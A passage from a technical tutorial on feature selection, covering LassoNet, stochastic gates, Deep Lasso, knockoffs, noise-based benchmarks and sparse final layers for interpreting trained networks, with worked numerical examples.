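A second difficulty is that the training problem is no longer convex. Suppose a network has one input x and one hidden unit that passes its value on unchanged, so the prediction is w · v · x, and the label is x. The weights w = v = 1 fit perfectly, and so do w = v = −1. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions would be just as good, but here it is w = v = 0, which predicts zero for every input. The group lasso penalty is convex, but adding it does not make the problem convex.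 Training can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, and the inputs it keeps may depend on the random weights it started from.

### LassoNet

LassoNet gives each input a single coefficient again. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from every input to the output, so that the prediction is

θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ + g(x),

where g is an ordinary network. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ(|θ₁| + … + |θₚ|), subject to a constraint on each first-layer weight:

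|wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every hidden unit k.

If θⱼ is zero, input j's first-layer weights must all be zero too. The multiplier M sets how large those weights may be relative to the direct connection. At M = 0, the hidden layers receive no input and the model is the lasso. As M grows without limit, the model becomes an ordinary unpenalized network. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 by default.

LassoNet can include even an input whose effect is entirely nonlinear, because it can enlarge that input's direct connection. After each gradient step, it finds the pair (θ, w) that best balances closeness to the current values against the penalty, subject to the constraint. Suppose an input has a direct connection of 0.05 and one hidden weight of 1, and the penalty for this step is 1. The lasso would set the direct connection to zero. With M = 10, LassoNet instead raises it to about 0.09, which allows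 a hidden weight of about 0.9. With M = 0.5, keeping the hidden weight would require a direct connection with too large a penalty, so both become zero.

LassoNet solves this small problem exactly, but the full training problem is still non-convex. When Lemhadri and colleagues started from an empty model and lowered λ, as one does for the lasso, LassoNet got stuck in local minima that predicted poorly on new data. They therefore train the full network first and then raise λ until no inputs remain. They report that computing the whole path takes little more computation than training one model.

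In one of their tests, the data consisted of 617 measurements of each recording of a person saying the name of a letter. A network retrained on the 50 measurements that LassoNet chose was 88.5% accurate, compared with 79.3% to 87.7% for three other selection methods and 95.3% for a network that used all 617. These results show that the selected inputs are informative, but not that they are the right ones. LassoNet gives no p-values, and Lemhadri and colleagues recommend checking its selections with separate statistical tests or expert knowledge. A small θⱼ also does not necessarily mean that the network depends little on input j, since later layers can amplify a small first-layer weight.

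They also point out that selecting raw inputs makes little sense when an input has no fixed meaning. In the cow photographs, a pixel may show grass in one picture and part of a cow in another.

*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) adapts LassoNet on the assumption that some spurious features are sensitive to small changes in the input and therefore make the selection unstable. That may be true of some, but a method that looks for instability could easily miss a large, stable feature such as a grassy background.

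*LassoFlexNet* (Lui, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed to compete with tree-based models, which often predict better from tables of data. The network learns a separate encoding for each column, then selects columns with a variant of the group lasso. These additions destabilised standard proximal training, so the researchers developed an optimiser that, according to the paper's summary, removes columns gradually. On 52 datasets, the network matched or outperformed leading tree-based models, with relative gains of up to 10%, so a network can select its inputs and still predict accurately.

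### Learned switches

Another method multiplies each input by a single adjustable factor before it enters the network. *Ensembled sparse-input hierarchical networks for high-dimensional datasets* (2020) puts an L1 penalty on these factors, and *LassoLayer* (Sudo, Teng and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar layer that can go in front of any network. Rescaling is a problem here too, because a network can halve a factor and double the weights that follow it without changing its output.

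An L0 penalty avoids this by counting the inputs that are switched on, whatever their size. But the count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In 2017, Louizos, Welling and Kingma got around this by making each switch random and penalising the expected number that are on, which changes smoothly as training adjusts the probabilities. Their switches can control single weights, hidden units or inputs.

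Stochastic gates, which Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues proposed in 2018, are a simpler version for inputs. On each training step, the network multiplies input j by

zⱼ = min(1, max(0, μⱼ + noise)),

where μⱼ is a number that training adjusts and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The gate is fully closed whenever μⱼ + noise is zero or less. The probability that it is at least partly open is therefore Φ(μⱼ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training minimises

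average prediction error + λ(Φ(μ₁/σ) + … + Φ(μₚ/σ)).

With σ = 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 is open 84% of the time and one with μ = −0.5 is open 16% of the time. If an input is useful, closing its gate increases the prediction error, so training raises its μ. If the input is useless, only the penalty has a consistent effect on μ, so μ falls. After training, the researcher removes the noise, and every input with μ at or below zero is permanently off.

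If a gate is closed, the network does not use that input. But the probability that a gate is open is not the probability that the feature is relevant. For example, if the grass flag and the sand flag carry the same information, training can open one gate and close the other. The problem also remains non-convex with gates, so training from a different starting point may select different features.

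All the methods so far choose one set of inputs for the whole dataset. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2022), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, argue that different groups of patients may need different sets. In their five-feature example, the label depends on the first three features in one group and on the last three in the other. A single selection would have to keep all five, although only three matter for any one patient. Their method therefore selects features separately for each data point.

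### Deep Lasso

Deep Lasso penalises the network's sensitivity to each input instead of its weights. For every training example, Cherepanova and colleagues calculate the derivative of the loss (the prediction error) with respect to input j, which measures how fast the error changes as that input changes. They collect these derivatives into a list dⱼ, with one entry per example, and minimise

prediction error + λ(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖dₚ‖).

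After training, ‖dⱼ‖ is also the input's importance score. Rescaling the layers does not affect it, because it depends only on the function the network computes. In the ReLU example above, x₁ and x₂ would be equally important if they had the same distribution. The method works with any differentiable model, including ones without an ordinary first layer.

For a linear model, a close variant of Deep Lasso is exactly the lasso. The variant uses derivatives of the model's output instead of its loss. If the output is β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + b, its derivative with respect to xⱼ is βⱼ for every example. With n examples, the list therefore has length √(n · βⱼ²) = √n · |βⱼ|, and the total penalty is

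λ√n(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|).

This is the lasso penalty with a different strength. In the version that uses the loss, if the loss on an example is the squared error e², its derivative with respect to input j is −2eβⱼ, so the penalty is the sum of the |βⱼ| multiplied by 2√(Σe²). This version still ranks the features by |βⱼ|, but the penalty weakens as the model's errors shrink.

The equivalence gives no guarantee for nonlinear networks. Deep Lasso does not disconnect inputs, so the researcher still has to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to keep. Derivatives also describe only the effect of small changes to an input. Suppose a network's output is flat when the grass flag is near 0, flat when it is near 1, and jumps in between. The derivative would be zero on every training example, although switching the flag would change the prediction. Even so, in Cherepanova and colleagues' tests with noisy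 copies of real features, Deep Lasso selected better inputs than the first-layer penalties did.

### Selection without a penalty

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the non-convex problem by selecting features before they train a network. They assume that the label is an unknown smooth function of a few features, plus noise. When the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the method has three steps:

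1. For each pair of features, average y · xⱼ · xₖ over the data. For each single feature, average y(xⱼ² − 1).
2. Arrange the averages in a matrix and find its leading eigenvectors, the directions in which its effect is strongest.
3. Keep the features that have large enough entries in those eigenvectors.

This works because, by Stein's formula, these averages equal the function's average second derivatives when data is unlimited. For example, if y = x₁², the average of x₁²(x₁² − 1) is 3 − 1 = 2, which is the second derivative. A feature that the function ignores has a row of zeros. When features are correlated, the method corrects for this with the inverse of their covariance matrix, so in principle it can exclude a redundant decoy that the lasso would keep.

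The guarantee is stronger than for the other methods. With p features, and under certain conditions on the function and the data, a sample size proportional to p² is enough to identify exactly the relevant features with high probability. If a screening step first discards features with small single-feature averages, the required sample size falls to a multiple of s · log p, where s is the number of relevant features. Neither result depends on the design of a network or on gradient descent.

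However, the method detects curvature, and a straight line has none. If y = 3x₁, the average of 3x₁(x₁² − 1) is zero, so the method misses the only relevant feature. Du and colleagues recommend a linear screening method for such cases. Screening can also miss a feature that acts only through a product such as x₁x₂, because the average for that feature alone is zero.

Their simulations show how the method copes with correlation. In one set, they used 2,000 samples and 3,000 features, and estimated the covariance matrix from the data. Neighbouring features had correlation ρ, features two places apart had ρ², and so on:

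| ρ | Share of relevant features found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99% |
| 0.4 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 79% |

Even at a correlation of 0.6, the method selected only about one irrelevant feature per run. In a separate comparison with correlations up to 0.5, the version with screening beat LassoNet and another neural method, Deep Feature Selection, in nearly every setting. The exception was a label built from squared terms, where LassoNet was almost perfect at every level of correlation. These correlations are all much lower than those between near-identical features, which cause problems for the lasso. If two features are exact copies, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the correction can't be computed.

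Du and colleagues also applied the three methods to genetic data from 755 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Each method selected 24 of 377 genetic variants associated with scores on a cognitive test, but any two lists shared only two or three variants. Two random lists of that length would share 1.5 on average. The agreement is somewhat better for genes, since all three methods selected variants in *NRAP*. Du and colleagues argue for their own list because more of its variants have known links to cognitive traits. But the lists overlap so little that a variant's appearance on any one of them is weak evidence that it matters.

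## Can added noise features show whether a selection is sound?

When several methods select different features from the same data, as in the Alzheimer's study, researchers usually have no known correct selection to compare them with. But they can add features that are certain to be useless, such as columns of random numbers, and count how many each method selects. A method that selects many random columns is probably selecting useless real features too.

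Suppose a dataset has 100 real features and a researcher adds 100 random columns. A method then selects 30 features, of which 6 are random columns. If it selects useless real features at the same rate as random columns, it has selected at most about 6 of them, since there are at most 100. Up to about a quarter of the 24 real features selected may be useless. The expected share of useless features among those selected is called the false discovery rate.

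This estimate depends on useless real features being no more likely to be selected than the added noise features, which is often false.

### Why shuffled features are too easy to reject

A common way to make useless features is to shuffle the values of real ones across the samples, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann did with the vitamin data. This breaks each feature's link to the label but keeps its values. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, show that a test based on shuffled features can badly underestimate the number of false selections. They generated 300 samples of 100 features, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two features and a label that depended on 30 of them. They used shuffled copies to decide how many features the lasso should keep, aiming for a false discovery rate of 20%. Over 1,000 trials, the actual rate was 45.6%.

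The lasso selects decoys, which are useless features correlated with the true ones, but it leaves out shuffled copies because they are correlated with almost nothing. A fair test therefore needs added features that are as easy to mistake for true ones as the decoys are.

### How to build a knockoff

Barber and Candès call such features knockoffs. In the same simulation, knockoffs gave a false discovery rate of 12.3%, safely below the 20% target. Each real feature xⱼ has a knockoff x̃ⱼ, and with standardised features the requirements are:

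- Any two knockoffs have the same correlation as the two real features they imitate.
- A knockoff has the same correlation with every other real feature as its original does.
- A knockoff's correlation with its own original is 1 − sⱼ, where sⱼ is between 0 and 1 and as large as the other requirements allow.

If there are at least twice as many samples as features, one formula gives all the knockoffs at once:

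X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + UC.

Here X is the table of real features, Σ is their correlation matrix, and S is a diagonal matrix of the values sⱼ. The columns of U are uncorrelated with each other and with every real feature, and C satisfies CᵀC = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The formula does not involve the label. If the real features are uncorrelated, every sⱼ can be 1 and the knockoffs are new columns of noise, so the simple test is sound.

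In the earlier three-feature example, the label was 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the decoy x₃ had a correlation of ⅔ with both x₁ and x₂. The knockoff of x₃ has the same two correlations, so x₃ and its knockoff both have a covariance of 10/3 with the label. The lasso is equally likely to pick either one. The true feature x₁ has a covariance of 2 with the label, but its knockoff has only 2(1 − s₁).

However, if all three features share the same s, the strong correlations in this example limit it to 0.11. The covariance of x₁'s knockoff with the label is then 1.77, close to x₁'s own covariance of 2, so distinguishing x₁ from its knockoff may take a lot of data. Knockoffs can guard against decoys, but they make true features harder to find when correlations are strong.

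The method relies on exchangeability. Swapping any of the real features with their knockoffs leaves every correlation among the features unchanged. If the swapped features are useless, the swap also leaves the distribution of the features' covariances with the label unchanged. A useless feature and its knockoff are therefore equally likely to look more relevant than the other.

### From scores to a guarantee

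The next step is to run the lasso on the real features and the knockoffs together. Let Zⱼ be the value of λ at which feature j first enters the model, and Z̃ⱼ the value at which its knockoff enters. The score is

Wⱼ = max(Zⱼ, Z̃ⱼ) if the real feature enters first, and −max(Zⱼ, Z̃ⱼ) if the knockoff does.

A large positive score is evidence for the real feature. Another possible score is the absolute coefficient of the feature minus that of its knockoff. Any score must change sign when the feature and its knockoff are swapped, and in this version of the method it must depend on the data only through the covariances.

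For a useless feature, the sign of W is a fair coin toss. The number of useless features with scores of −t or lower is therefore a good estimate of the number with scores of t or higher. Barber and Candès use this to set the threshold T for a target false discovery rate q. T is the smallest t, among the sizes of the nonzero scores, for which

(number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

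The method selects every feature with a score of at least T. A stricter version, knockoff+, adds 1 to the top of the fraction. Suppose there are 13 features with these scores:

6.1, 5.4, 4.8, 4.0, 3.5, 2.9, −2.2, 1.9, 1.6, 1.2, −0.9, −0.5, 0.3.

The table shows the two fractions at some of the possible thresholds.

| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Knockoff | Knockoff+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
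| 2.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

With a target of 20%, the basic method sets T at 1.2 and selects nine features. Knockoff+ sets it at 2.9 and selects six.

The added 1 matters most when there are few discoveries. If all the features are useless, the feature whose score is largest in absolute value has a 50% chance of a positive sign. When the sign is positive, the basic fraction at that score is 0/1, so the method selects at least that feature, and everything it selects is a mistake. Its false discovery rate overall is therefore at least 50%, whatever the target. Barber and Candès prove only that the basic method controls a slightly modified rate, which is close to the real one when the selection is large.

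For knockoff+, they prove that the false discovery rate is at most q if the label follows a linear formula with normally distributed noise and there are at least twice as many samples as features. With fewer samples, but still more than the number of features, a modified version gives nearly the same guarantee. The proof shows that the share of mistakes is at most q times

(useless features with W ≥ T) / (1 + useless features with W ≤ −T).

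Because the signs are coin tosses, this fraction is at most 1 on average. For example, with two useless features and a threshold low enough to include both, it is 2 with probability ¼, ½ with probability ½, and otherwise 0, which averages 0.75. The guarantee holds on average over repeated datasets, so any single selection may contain a larger share of mistakes than the target. Knockoff+ also cannot return a very short list unless it is empty. At a target of 20%, it has to select at least five features or none, because the lowest possible estimate of the share of mistakes among four features is 1/4, which is above 0.2.

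### Knockoffs for any kind of model

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removed the linear assumption. Its model-X knockoffs work however the label depends on the features, even when there are more features than samples. But the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the features. Exchangeability is also a stronger requirement here, because swapping features with their knockoffs must preserve the whole joint distribution, including nonlinear relationships. The knockoffs must also carry no extra information about the label given the real features.

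Researchers sometimes know this distribution because they control it, as in genetic crossing experiments. In other cases they can estimate it from a large amount of unlabelled data. Candès and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the method still works when the distribution is estimated. On British data about Crohn's disease, it made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, although the guarantee for those discoveries depends on how accurate the model of the genetic data is.

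Model-X knockoffs are used to find the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the label. A redundant decoy is outside this set, so selecting it counts as a false discovery. Testing each feature on its own shows only whether it is associated with the label, and a decoy is. Candès and colleagues point out that p-values from such tests are generally invalid as evidence that a feature adds information to the others.

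Knockoffs can miss a needed feature when one feature exactly determines another. In the cropped cow photographs, the sand flag is always the opposite of the grass flag. To preserve that relationship after a swap, each flag's knockoff has to be identical to the flag itself. Both scores are then zero, so the method selects neither flag, although a classifier needs one of them. The guarantee still holds, because it only limits false selections.

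The guarantee also concerns the information in the data, and not which features a particular trained model uses.

### Comparing features with the best of the noise

A more recent method returns to simple random columns. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, describe noise-augmented bootstrap selection:

1. Standardise the real features and add a few columns of random numbers.
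2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample of the rows with replacement and has the same size as the original dataset.
3. Train a model on it and record an importance score for every feature.
4. Subtract the highest score among the noise features from each real feature's score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each real feature's differences tend to be positive.
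6. Correct the p-values for the number of features tested, and keep the features that remain significant.

The method works with any model that provides importance scores. The main setting is the number of noise features, l. If a useless feature is statistically interchangeable with the noise, it outscores all l noise features with probability 1/(l + 1). With four noise features and 100 bootstrap samples, it would outscore them in 20 samples on average. Adding more noise features lets fewer useless features pass the test, but also fewer weakly relevant ones.

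The p-values are less reliable than they look, because the Wilcoxon test treats the bootstrap samples as independent when they all come from the same dataset. If a useless feature happens to fit the labels slightly better than a single noise feature does, it will tend to do so in most of the bootstrap samples too, and drawing more of them will make this chance difference look more significant. With one noise feature, the chance of wrongly keeping a useless feature could approach 50% as the number of bootstrap samples grows. Using more noise features reduces this risk. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is approximate and that the dependence between samples needs further theoretical work.

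In the paper's simulations, the method found more of the true features than model-X knockoffs or Boruta, which compares real features with shuffled copies in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The paper reports that Boruta made more false discoveries as the correlations increased, while the method controlled false positives. Results on real data were mixed. On credit card fraud, the method kept 24% of the features and slightly improved fraud detection. On recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, it kept only two features, and the correlation between predictions and labels was 0.15, compared with 0.29 for Boruta.

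Knockoffs kept every feature in six of the eight datasets in the paper's main comparison. This is hard to reconcile with the simulations, where Sinha and colleagues found knockoffs too conservative, so the comparison is weak evidence against knockoffs.

The method also tests a weaker claim than knockoffs do. Its null hypothesis is that a feature, taken alone, is independent of the label. A decoy is not independent of the label, so selecting one counts as a success.

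### Noise that resembles the real features

Cherepanova and colleagues varied the structure of the added features to see whether it changes which methods do well. They used 12 real datasets and made three kinds of extra features:

- **Random:** columns of normally distributed noise.
- **Corrupted:** copies of real features with noise added.
- **Second-order:** products of randomly chosen real features.

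The extra features made up 50% or 75% of the features in each dataset. Each method ranked all the features, and the researchers kept the top-ranked ones, as many as the dataset had originally. They then trained a new network on those features and measured how well it predicted. This is fairer than counting how many extra features each method selected, since an extra feature that is the product of two original ones can be more useful than either.

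The table gives the mean rank of some of the methods with 75% extra features and a plain network as the final model. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 9, and the nine entries include training on all features without selection. XGBoost builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate test | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
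| Lasso | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

The univariate test is an F-test, which scores each feature separately. For a numerical label, the score depends on the feature's correlation with the label. For classes, it compares the differences between the class averages with the spread within each class. This test was among the best methods when the added features were random noise, but barely better than no selection when they were corrupted copies. On a dataset of forest types, the network's accuracy after F-test selection was 97.0% with random noise added, 94.1% with corrupted copies and 48.8% with products. Without selection, its accuracy with products was 96.9%.

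The failure on corrupted copies follows from how the test works. With n samples, the F-score of a feature whose correlation with a numerical label is r is

F = (n − 2)r² / (1 − r²),

so ranking features by F is the same as ranking them by the size of r. Suppose a dataset has four independent features, and that x₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and x₂ a correlation of 0.3, while the other two are useless. We add three copies of each feature, with noise as large as the feature itself. Each copy of x₁ then has a correlation of 0.8/√2 = 0.57 with the label, so all three copies rank above x₂. If the researcher keeps four features, the selection is x₁ and its three copies. A linear model trained on them can explain 64% of the variance in the label, while x₁ and x₂ together would explain 73%.

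More data does not help, because the correlations themselves are in the wrong order. An F-score does not reflect what the other features already provide, so the test cannot detect redundancy, whereas the lasso can. In this example, once the lasso has included x₁, the covariance of x₁ with the residual is λ, while that of each standardised copy is only 0.71λ. A feature needs a covariance of λ to enter, so with enough data the lasso leaves the copies out. Its middling rank in the benchmark must have other causes, and one likely cause is that it can only fit linear relationships.

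Deep Lasso, which penalises a network's sensitivity to its inputs, had the best mean rank on both corrupted and second-order features. Cherepanova and colleagues developed both Deep Lasso and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. With a transformer as the final model and 50% extra features, XGBoost ranked slightly better than Deep Lasso on corrupted copies (2.42 against 2.67). The univariate test ranked 6.17, so its failure does not depend on which final network is used.

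### The case for the F-test

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, gave more favourable results for the F-test. It compared 15 methods, including random selection, on 71 real datasets. It measured predictive performance with five final models, as well as two properties that matter for interpretation.

Stability is how similar a method's selections are across 25 bootstrap samples of the same data. The score corrects for chance, so random selection gets about 0 and identical selections get 1. Validity is the share of selected features that are original rather than added noise. To measure it, the researchers added columns of normally distributed noise equal to 50%, 75%, or 100% of the number of original features.

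The table gives validity for the smallest and largest amounts of noise. The last column shows how much each method reduced prediction error relative to random selection. CART is a single decision tree.

| Method | Stability | Validity, 50% noise | Validity, 100% noise | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-test | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 22.8% |
| Elastic net | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 21.9% |
| Lasso | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 20.9% |
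| Random forest | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 26.2% |
| CART | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 23.8% |
| Random selection | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0% |

With equal numbers of real and noise features, noise made up 15% of the F-test's selections, 27% of the lasso's and 41% of CART's. Random forests gave the best predictions, but the F-test had the highest stability and validity of all 15 methods and was very fast. Schäfer and colleagues therefore recommend the F-test for interpretation.

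SelectArena also notes that its noise is independent of both the label and the informative features, which is simpler than what methods face in practice. The F-test did well on this kind of noise in 2023 too, so the two benchmarks agree where they overlap. SelectArena's validity scores do not show how the F-test would handle corrupted copies.

The validity score also favours methods that ignore redundancy, because it counts every original feature as a correct choice. Each method must return a fixed number of features, so one that discards a redundant real feature may have to include a noise feature instead, which lowers its score. A benchmarked method that searches for a Markov blanket scored 0.62 at the lowest noise level, below the 0.68 for random selection. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that this is because it removes redundant features. They also note that requiring a fixed number of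 features may understate the performance of the lasso and elastic net, which normally determine how many to keep.

Stability has a similar bias. When two features are nearly identical, the lasso may keep a different one in each bootstrap sample. The F-test gives both nearly the same score, so it tends to keep or reject them together. This makes the F-test's list more repeatable, but not necessarily more informative.

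A method can reject random noise and give repeatable results without finding features that help to predict the label. The clearest example is the Laplacian score, which ignores the label and rates features by how well they preserve the similarities between neighbouring data points. It had a stability of 0.66 and a validity of 0.88 at the lowest noise level, close to the F-test on both. But models trained on its selections had 19% more error than models trained on randomly selected features.

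Real datasets also contain redundant features, yet the F-test's selections predicted well across all 71 datasets. A dataset in which three quarters of the features are corrupted copies or products is a harsher test than most of these. Redundancy should do the most harm when only a few features can be selected, and the results fit this pattern, since CART ranked better with short feature lists and the F-test with long ones.

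The recommendation is therefore sound for someone who wants a repeatable list of features that are individually associated with the label, but not for someone who wants a short list without duplicates, especially if the data contains many derived or repeated measurements. The F-test also cannot show which features a trained model uses, because it does not involve a model.

### Features that matter only in combination

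The F-test can also miss indispensable features. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, generated datasets in which the relevant features affect the label nonlinearly. In one, called XOR, two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is above 0.5. As with the first two features in Kohavi and John's example, neither is informative alone, so no test of single features can detect them. With 2,048 features, each relevant feature would have about a one in 1,000 chance of ranking in an F-test's top two.

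In another dataset, RING, the "yes" examples form a ring around the centre of a square. Each of the two relevant features has the same average for "yes" and "no", so an F-test misses them too. A test for nonlinear relationships could find them, because the two groups are spread differently around that average.

Random columns are enough to reveal this kind of failure, because the F-test would select them as often as the relevant features. Knockoffs would still limit false discoveries, but with scores from a linear lasso they would have little chance of finding the relevant features in either dataset. Model-X knockoffs can instead use scores from a nonlinear model, and could then find the features if that model can learn the pattern.

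A neural network may not learn the relationship between the features and the label, even though it can represent it. Passemiers and colleagues tested feature selection methods on datasets of 1,000 samples each, adding more and more irrelevant features. Most of the neural selection methods had trouble even with relatively few irrelevant features, as did methods that score inputs by the gradients of a trained network. The best performers were random forests, TreeSHAP (which computes Shapley values for tree models), mRMR (which selects features that are informative about the label but not redundant with each other), and LassoNet, the only neural network in the group.

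## What does a sparse final layer reveal about a trained network?

Selecting individual pixels makes little sense for photographs, but a trained network turns the pixels into features, and its final layer usually computes each class's score as a linear combination of them. A sparsity penalty can therefore select among these features just as it selects among the columns of a table.

Wong and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021. It has four steps:

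1. Run the training examples through a trained network and record the features that reach its final layer.
2. Replace the final layer with a new linear one, fitted to the same labels with an elastic net. The rest of the network stays as it was.
3. Choose a point on the regularisation path that gives up little accuracy.
4. For each class, inspect the few features whose weights are not zero.

Wong and colleagues' main example was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The original final layer is dense: every class has a weight for each of the network's 2,048 features, or about two million weights in total. Existing elastic net software was too slow for a layer this size. On a smaller problem with 50,000 images, it took nearly 13 hours, while a new solver they wrote took 33 minutes. The new solver fitted the whole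 ImageNet path in about six hours. Several later projects have used it.

The new layer needed only about 20 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%. The effect on accuracy varies with the task. Accuracy fell by almost six points on a set of ten kinds of scene, but rose from 72.7% to 77.1% on insulting comments. *CI-CBM* (2026), which trains a network on new classes in stages, also found a sparse final layer slightly more accurate than a dense one.

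### Do the top features suffice?

A simpler approach is to keep the dense layer and look only at its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by keeping only the top features for each class (ten for images, five for text), and then by removing only those features. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Task | Final layer | All features | Top only | Without top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
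| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten scenes | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten scenes | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Film reviews | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The film reviews are the clearest case. The task is to tell positive sentences from negative ones, so guessing would score about 50%. The dense layer's top five features barely beat that on their own, and removing them barely lowers accuracy, so inspecting only those five would reveal very little about how the classifier works. The sparse layer's accuracy, by contrast, depends entirely on its top five features.

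For the scenes, the dense layer's top ten features are sufficient, but so are the other 2,038, because the two groups carry much of the same information. Removing a misleading feature from the top ten therefore might not change the predictions.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

A short list of features is only useful if people can tell what the features respond to. For images, Wong and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate each feature. They then showed people five of the features that a final layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class's name. Each person had to pick which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability of belonging to that class.

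People chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Recognising the hidden class does not fully explain their success with the sparse layer, because they still chose correctly 57.3% of the time when the photograph the model scored highest for that class showed something else.

This study used a different network from the one with 72.24% accuracy. It had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to mislead it, which tends to produce features that are easier to picture. Its sparse version was 57.65% accurate and used about 39 features per class. People might do worse with a standard network, because pictures of its features are often hard to interpret. Five features also make up a much larger part of a sparse layer than of a dense one, which probably explains some of the gap.

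Ablation, or setting a feature to zero, tests more directly whether the model uses that feature. For 26% of the same network's mistakes, ablating a single feature was enough to correct the answer, which shows that the sparse model depends on these features. People shown a misclassified photograph beside a picture of the feature responsible judged that the two matched 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. Wong and colleagues traced one mistake to a feature that responds to red tips, and suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips to correct it.

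### A bias that changed direction

The most useful result concerns two versions of BERT that detect toxic comments. The first, Toxic-BERT, had learned to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Its developers trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to correct this.

Wong and colleagues refitted the final layer of each model and listed the words that most strongly activated the remaining features. In the sparse Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the words listed for features that indicate toxicity. They made up only 7.5% for the dense layer's top ten features, which made the known bias much harder to see. Researchers had originally measured this bias by collecting labels for the groups that each comment mentioned, but the sparse layer showed it without those labels.

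In Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity. But they made up 43% of the words listed for features that indicate a comment is *not* toxic, so the training apparently reversed the bias instead of removing it.

The researchers tested this prediction by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, while the original Debiased-BERT, with its dense layer, did so for 62.2% of the same comments.

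The second figure matters more because it is for the model people use. It may slightly overstate the effect, since the researchers chose comments that the sparse model got right, and the original model may have missed some of them even without the extra word. But the original model was 91.6% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so such cases can explain only a minority of the 62.2%.

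The flips may also reflect fairly small changes in the score. In the three examples that Wong and colleagues print, the score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and ends between 0.45 and 0.49, with the cutoff at 0.5. Adding a neutral word to the same comments would show how much of the change is due to the religious meaning.

### Is the sparse version still the same model?

The obvious objection to the method is that it explains a different model from the one people wanted to understand. The two models share their internal features, but the new final layer weights them differently, so a feature that matters to one model may not matter to the other.

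The cow classifier shows how misleading this could be. Suppose one internal feature is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and 20 others are +1 on grass and −1 on sand. The original final layer gives shape a weight of 1 and each ground feature a weight of 0.1. For a cow on sand, the score is 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1, so the classifier wrongly labels it a camel.

We can refit the layer with a lasso, coding cows as +1 and camels as −1. In the training photographs, shape always matches the label, so it enters first, with a coefficient of 1 − λ. The residual is λ times shape. Each ground feature has a correlation of 0.9 with shape, so its covariance with the residual is 0.9λ, which is too small for it to enter. The refitted layer therefore uses only shape. Someone inspecting this layer would conclude that the classifier ignores the ground, although the original classifier misclassifies every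 cow on sand.

Wong and colleagues showed people photographs from two classes that activated the same feature. They asked whether the photographs shared a visible pattern and, if so, whether it was part of the objects or their surroundings. People found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer but, surprisingly, judged a smaller share of its patterns to be spurious, meaning part of the surroundings.

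There are two possible explanations for this, which the study cannot separate. The features in the dense layer may be harder to interpret, so people more often settled on something in the background. Or the refit may have dropped some of the background features that the original relies on, as in the cow example. If so, the sparse layer is a better classifier in that respect but a worse guide to the original. Deep feature reweighting retrains the final layer specifically to remove a shortcut in this way.

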